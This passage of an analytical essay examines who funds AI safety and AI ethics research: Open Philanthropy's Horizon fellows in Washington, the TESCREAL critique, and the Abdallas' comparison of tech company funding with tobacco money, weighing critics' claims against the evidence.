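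Ahmed raised the more serious problem of undisclosed funding in her interview with Hendrix. A scholar had once asked her whether people in AI safety disclose their funding, as researchers paid by tobacco companies are expected to. She answered that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism. Outsiders can't account for a funder's influence if they don't know who the funder is. But Ahmed didn't say how common such posts were, and Open Philanthropy published many of its grants and its staff's conflicts of interest.

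The study plausibly explains how the AI safety community holds together, but it can't show that the field is more closed than others, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study other groups in depth. Some of the field's critics have formed a close group too. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the issue of First Monday, told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power that were hard to publish elsewhere, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the computing community. Alignment researchers could give a similar reason for building their own forums.

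*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on who funds the research. Under its code of conduct, researchers would publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to make a system fail, so that people outside the community could check their claims.

### Gebru and Torres on the donors' ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, made a broader criticism with Émile Torres, who had spent ten years in the movement they were attacking. They used the acronym TESCREAL to group effective altruism with transhumanism (the wish to transform human beings through technology) and several related ideologies.

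Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invested billions in the race to build superhuman AI, but not why anybody founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In Torres's view, the founders had come to believe that superhuman AI would bring either utopia or extinction, and safety research grew out of the same belief. Donors who pay for this research would therefore be supporting a movement that helped create the danger. Torres also objected that a narrow group, mostly white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley, was choosing a future for everybody else.

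This is partly true. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, and Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic. But Torres went too far in claiming that people almost certainly would not be talking about human-level AI without these ideologies, since computer scientists had pursued it since the 1950s. The label also covers people who wanted very different things. Thiel apparently wanted faster innovation, while Karnofsky came to fear what it might produce. And a danger may be real even if the belief in it has an unattractive history.

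Metcalf argued more simply that rich donors leave less room for other views. He told Hendrix that non-profits tied to these ideas spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but he didn't give a source. Politico had put the cost of the first group of fellows at nearly $3 million.

### Funded advisers in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. The three senators leading work on AI for Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

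Think tanks received much more. Open Philanthropy gave $15.5 million to RAND in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. It had also given $97 million since 2019 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that it funded almost entirely.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that attention to the risk of extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also feared that Open Philanthropy's experts would help large AI companies by promoting licences for advanced AI. If companies must pass expensive tests before training a powerful model, OpenAI can afford them but a small rival may not be able to. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected that fellows shouldn't work on matters in which their funder has an interest.

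Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the organization also funded people who didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. He argued that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones, which don't build such models. Moskovitz promised that any profit from his investment in Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its findings.

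The reporting undermined some of these assurances. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though the document also welcomed other views. A RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked recipients of a later email to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal wasn't final.

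Raji's point about licences is less convincing as a charge against the donors, because two companies with ties to Open Philanthropy disagreed about the policy that was supposed to benefit both. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

Politico established who paid the advisers and where they worked, but did not show that they changed a law. In another Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said that funded staff were skewing the discussion. Senators' offices replied that the senators made their own decisions. The evidence of influence is stronger for testimony than for the fellows. After hearing Alstott and others testify, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

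None of this suggests that AI risk researchers had lost standing with the government. Congressional offices lacked staff who understood technology, so they took the fellows, and Zwetsloot himself hoped that such programmes would become unnecessary. The researchers attracted more criticism as officials began to listen to them.

### How others reused the charge

Raji had complained that the network might help large companies avoid regulation, but other writers soon changed the accusation. In a Fortune newsletter a few days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". This was exaggerated, because Horizon listed its fellows' placements on its website. The Daily Caller News Foundation called the funder "left-wing billionaire-backed", which gave readers a partisan reason to distrust it.

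By 2025 the charge had become part of the dispute over selling advanced AI chips abroad. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described Horizon's original $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy while discussing export controls. It reported that effective altruists and national security hawks tended to favour controls, partly to slow China's military use of AI and partly to keep enough chips for American firms. Altman was among those who disputed the second reason, saying American firms weren't short of chips.

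In 2023, critics had said that Horizon's grant might help OpenAI, but the grant later appeared in an account of export controls, a policy that OpenAI's chief executive had questioned. Horizon's funding is a reason to look carefully at its fellows' advice, but not a way to judge whether export controls are a good idea. Hawks who had never taken money from Moskovitz also supported the controls.

The charge had not kept the field's researchers out of government. According to Transformer, Paul Christiano, a former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation around the end of 2025.

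### Access to officials and distance from the public

AI safety groups have put less effort into winning over the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field excluded the public "by design", preferring long blog posts and private meetings with executives and policymakers. That approach may have made sense when few people took the subject seriously.

Some effective altruists think the preference also affects what donors will pay for. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a participant cited the activist Holly Elmore's claim that many of the movement's institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they fear losing influence. If she is right, donors have bought access to powerful people partly by giving up public support.

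The public's opinion of AI safety research is hard to measure. Transformer suggests that AI safety researchers gave up some of the public's trust in scientists by leaving academic institutions. It cites a Pew survey in which the great majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's interest. But the survey was about scientists in general, so it doesn't show whether people trust AI safety researchers less or know who funds them.

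### Company money in AI ethics

Raji works in AI ethics, the study of the harms AI does now. Researchers in AI ethics often accuse AI safety of taking attention from them. The field has itself taken money from the companies it studies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. From 1954, tobacco companies paid for independent research on smoking and health, though most of it had little to do with the effects of smoking. They cited the research in court as proof of their social responsibility.

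Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked up every tenure-track research professor of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They used the professors' websites and CVs to find out who had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted a professor as working on ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

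| Professors | Company funding | No company funding | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases | Funded, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

When student funding and past employment were also counted, 32 of the 33 ethics professors with known histories had some financial connection with these companies. The main conference on fairness and accountability in computing had taken company money every year since it began. Of the 17 opinion pieces on AI's social effects found in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had at least one author who had taken company money.

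The figures show that company money was common, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions. Among professors whose funding was known, those in ethics were no more likely to have taken it than AI professors in general. In these figures, a single award from years earlier counts the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that four elite departments don't represent all universities, and said they couldn't prove that the companies meant to influence academics. They thought intentions mattered less than incentives, because a professor who needs money will tend to propose work that a company might like. Mohamed Abdalla didn't think Google had a malicious plan, according to New Statesman (2021), but he worried about what later managers might do with the same power.

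Several technology companies had helped found the Partnership on AI, a body meant to develop good practice. The human rights group Access Now left it, saying that it had not changed its corporate members' attitudes. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, said in VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common* that changing large companies' behaviour is slow. Other defenders of the companies told the Abdallas that peer review was enough protection. The Abdallas answered that medical journals had peer review too, but public health researchers still didn't consider it a solution to tobacco money.

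Abdalla and Abdalla favoured cutting or severely limiting financial ties between companies and academics, because disclosure only reveals a conflict of interest. Academics who gave up company money would need another funder, and public funders also take private money. Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million NSF programme on fairness in AI, and Open Philanthropy later helped to pay for NSF's programme on AI safety. A reader commenting on Transformer pointed out that only researchers rich enough to pay for their own work escape the preferences of a company, university or donor. Critics of AI ethics could therefore question the motives of any funder that replaced a company.
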